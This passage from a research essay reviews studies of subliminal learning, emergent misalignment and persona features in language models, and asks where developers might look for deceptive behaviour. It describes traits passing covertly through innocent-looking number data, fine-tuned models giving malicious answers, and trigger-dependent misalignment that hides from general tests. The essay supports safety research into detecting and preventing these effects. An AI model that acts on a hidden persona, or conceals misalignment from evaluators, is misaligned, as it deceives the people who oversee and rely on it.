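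Demski replied that an argument that training will avoid deception has to account for the network's initial state. Such arguments usually claim that training won't make an honest network deceptive, and assume that a random network is honest. If the random network already contains deceptive hypotheses, that assumption is false and the argument fails. Demski accepted that the benign majority might be enough to repair the argument, if the mathematics worked out. The problem would also go away if tickets became deceptive only through training, but Demski thought this fitted the original lottery ticket hypothesis better than the tangent-space version.

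Demski's demand is reasonable, and we can answer it fairly well for random weights. Untrained transformers can't even copy a repeated sequence, and Martinelli and colleagues' experiments show that a promising subnetwork often fails once other neurons surround it. But most developers who fine-tune a model start with weights pretrained on a great deal of text about liars and villains, so the assumption of an innocent starting point is much harder to defend.

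### Subliminal learning

Shared starting weights can also let one model's traits spread to another. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire a preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
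2. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The student then chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

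Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies MNIST digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digits or labels, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. In Li and colleagues' version, the student reached 75.2% when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.5%, about chance, when it didn't.

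Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why shared weights help. The main idea is short. Let both networks start at $\theta_0$, and suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For an unrelated input, let $g$ be the list of slopes of one output at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $g\cdot\Delta$. To reduce the squared difference, the student takes a step $\Delta_S = \eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is then

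$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta = \eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2 \ge 0 .$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on digits, a small enough student step also reduces the error on digits, or at worst leaves it about the same. The extra outputs can teach the student about digits because they use the same hidden neurons as the digit outputs. When Li and colleagues trained only the weights from the hidden neurons to the extra outputs, accuracy stayed at 8.4%. If the student and teacher start from different random weights, most of the difference between them comes from initialization, and matching the teacher's outputs no longer moves the student towards the digit task.

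The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that over a whole run, the student's gradient pointed slightly towards the digit task on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When they removed the part of each update that would have helped with digits, the student still learned to match the extra outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This weak but persistent overlap therefore produced nearly all of the student's improvement on digits.

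This doesn't mean that digit recognition was latent in the random weights. Li and colleagues' untrained network got 8.4% of digits right, and the change $\Delta$ came from the teacher's training on labelled digits. The shared initial weights let the teacher pass on what it learned, but they don't already contain it. The inequality holds for any $\Delta$, so a teacher trained to call every 3 a 7 could pass on that error through the same initial weights.

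### What the language models share

In the language-model experiments, the teacher and student normally share pretrained weights, so their shared starting point contains much more than random numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to study how a trait passes from teacher to student. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Instructing the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding one such vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

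For some animals, including frogs and giraffes, the steering vectors couldn't change the original model's preferences, and preferences for those animals didn't transfer. A student can apparently acquire a trait this way only if the starting model has a usable representation of it. That representation was active at the start of fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that it was active at random initialization. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, and students learned those too, although the vectors carried no recognisable trait. We would expect this if the weights determine how information is encoded and the teacher determines what information is passed on.

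*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates the data. On that account, the teacher and student need the same initial weights because training on similar data wouldn't give them the same accidental connections between numbers and animals. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the initial weights have to match. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. Some published models that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out to share them, so Tang and colleagues trained two new ones.

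| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing initial weights clearly helps in Pythia, but some transfer happens without it. In OLMo, another family of models, sharing only the pretraining text worked slightly better than sharing only the initial weights. This limits what we can conclude from the MNIST result, because the teacher and student in that experiment started with only their random weights in common, whereas separately trained language models can develop similar structure from similar text.

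Models also passed on a preference this way only after they had learned enough in pretraining. In one set of experiments, the students wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token. Teachers and students taken from step 1,000 of pretraining showed almost no transfer, but by step 4,000 it was present in every condition. A teacher from step 2,000 could influence students from much later in pretraining, but a student from step 2,000 learned almost nothing, even from later teachers.

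Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to frozen weights, but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Blank and colleagues did not get the effect with plain SGD. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia with plain SGD on all the weights, so the effect isn't just an artefact of LoRA. But their strongest results between different models often took so much training that the student got worse at modelling language.

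### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code without warning the user.

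Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity, using text from its pretraining data. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

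The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may learn many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then amplifies a malicious character because it makes the bad advice more likely.

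Two further results fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment, although a reward gives the model much less information than a full set of written answers. This suggests that the model didn't have to learn malice in detail. The change was also easy to reverse: after 120 examples of secure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the main test, though some kinds of misbehaviour didn't return fully to their original level on a broader one. The malicious persona may still remain after such a reversal, as the models that had merely stopped writing plot twists show.

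Nadaf tested more directly whether the structure existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The main differences for each topic define a small set of directions, or subspace. The subspaces for four unrelated topics overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

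Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activity throughout training:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed during training | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, with the persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |

This is good evidence that the bad advice made use of something already in the model. It is weaker evidence that the subspace is specifically about misalignment, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can damage the model's ability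 to keep different characters apart, as well as making a bad one more prominent. If so, selecting an existing character would be only part of the explanation.

It's less clear when these features first form. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched a million web documents for text associated with the features that cause misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. So the documents may help explain what the features represent but not be enough to make an assistant act on them.

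Nadaf's model had already been through instruction training, so that experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment even in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which makes safety training an unlikely source. Looking for the same features in successive snapshots from pretraining would show more precisely when they formed. These results all concern pretrained or instruction-tuned weights, so they aren't evidence that the random initial weights contained a villain persona.

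### Where to look for unwanted behaviour

Inspecting random initial weights would make sense if deception were active at the start. If deception can only be obtained by pruning, a good enough search would find a deceptive subnetwork in every large random network, so finding one would not distinguish a dangerous initialization from a safe one. If the initial weights merely favour deception, a developer could tell only by knowing the finished circuit. Researchers know the finished circuit for modular addition but not the one for deception. Recording the initial weights is still useful, because a student model is more likely to pick up hidden traits from a teacher model that started from the same weights.

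Pretrained weights are a more promising place to look, since Nadaf found the persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning. Its presence alone isn't a warning sign, because a model needs some representation of bad characters to write a convincing villain. When Nadaf restricted how fine-tuning could change weights associated with the persona, the model also became worse at portraying villains. The concern is whether training makes the persona more active in the assistant's ordinary answers.

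Developers can watch for that during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise when only 5% of the training data was bad, but their behavioural tests didn't detect misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The first training step is harder to interpret. Nadaf found that a first step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than one on the same code in an educational setting, but ordinary chat data pushed it further than either, so an alarm based on that measure alone would go off for harmless data.

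Monitoring can also miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models were misaligned only in contexts that resembled their training data. Mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, hid the problem from general tests without removing it.

With a backdoor like the one in Demski's argument, T and T′ differ in their data, so it makes sense to look there. But reading the data may not be enough. The stories about villains looked worse than they were, and the lists of numbers looked harmless. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher put each number first. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. *Knowingly Wrong* mentions a 2025 method that measures how strongly training data activates a model's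 persona directions and flags suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. Because it tests the data against the model that will learn from it, it could catch examples that look innocent to a human reader. But it can only flag traits whose directions have already been found.
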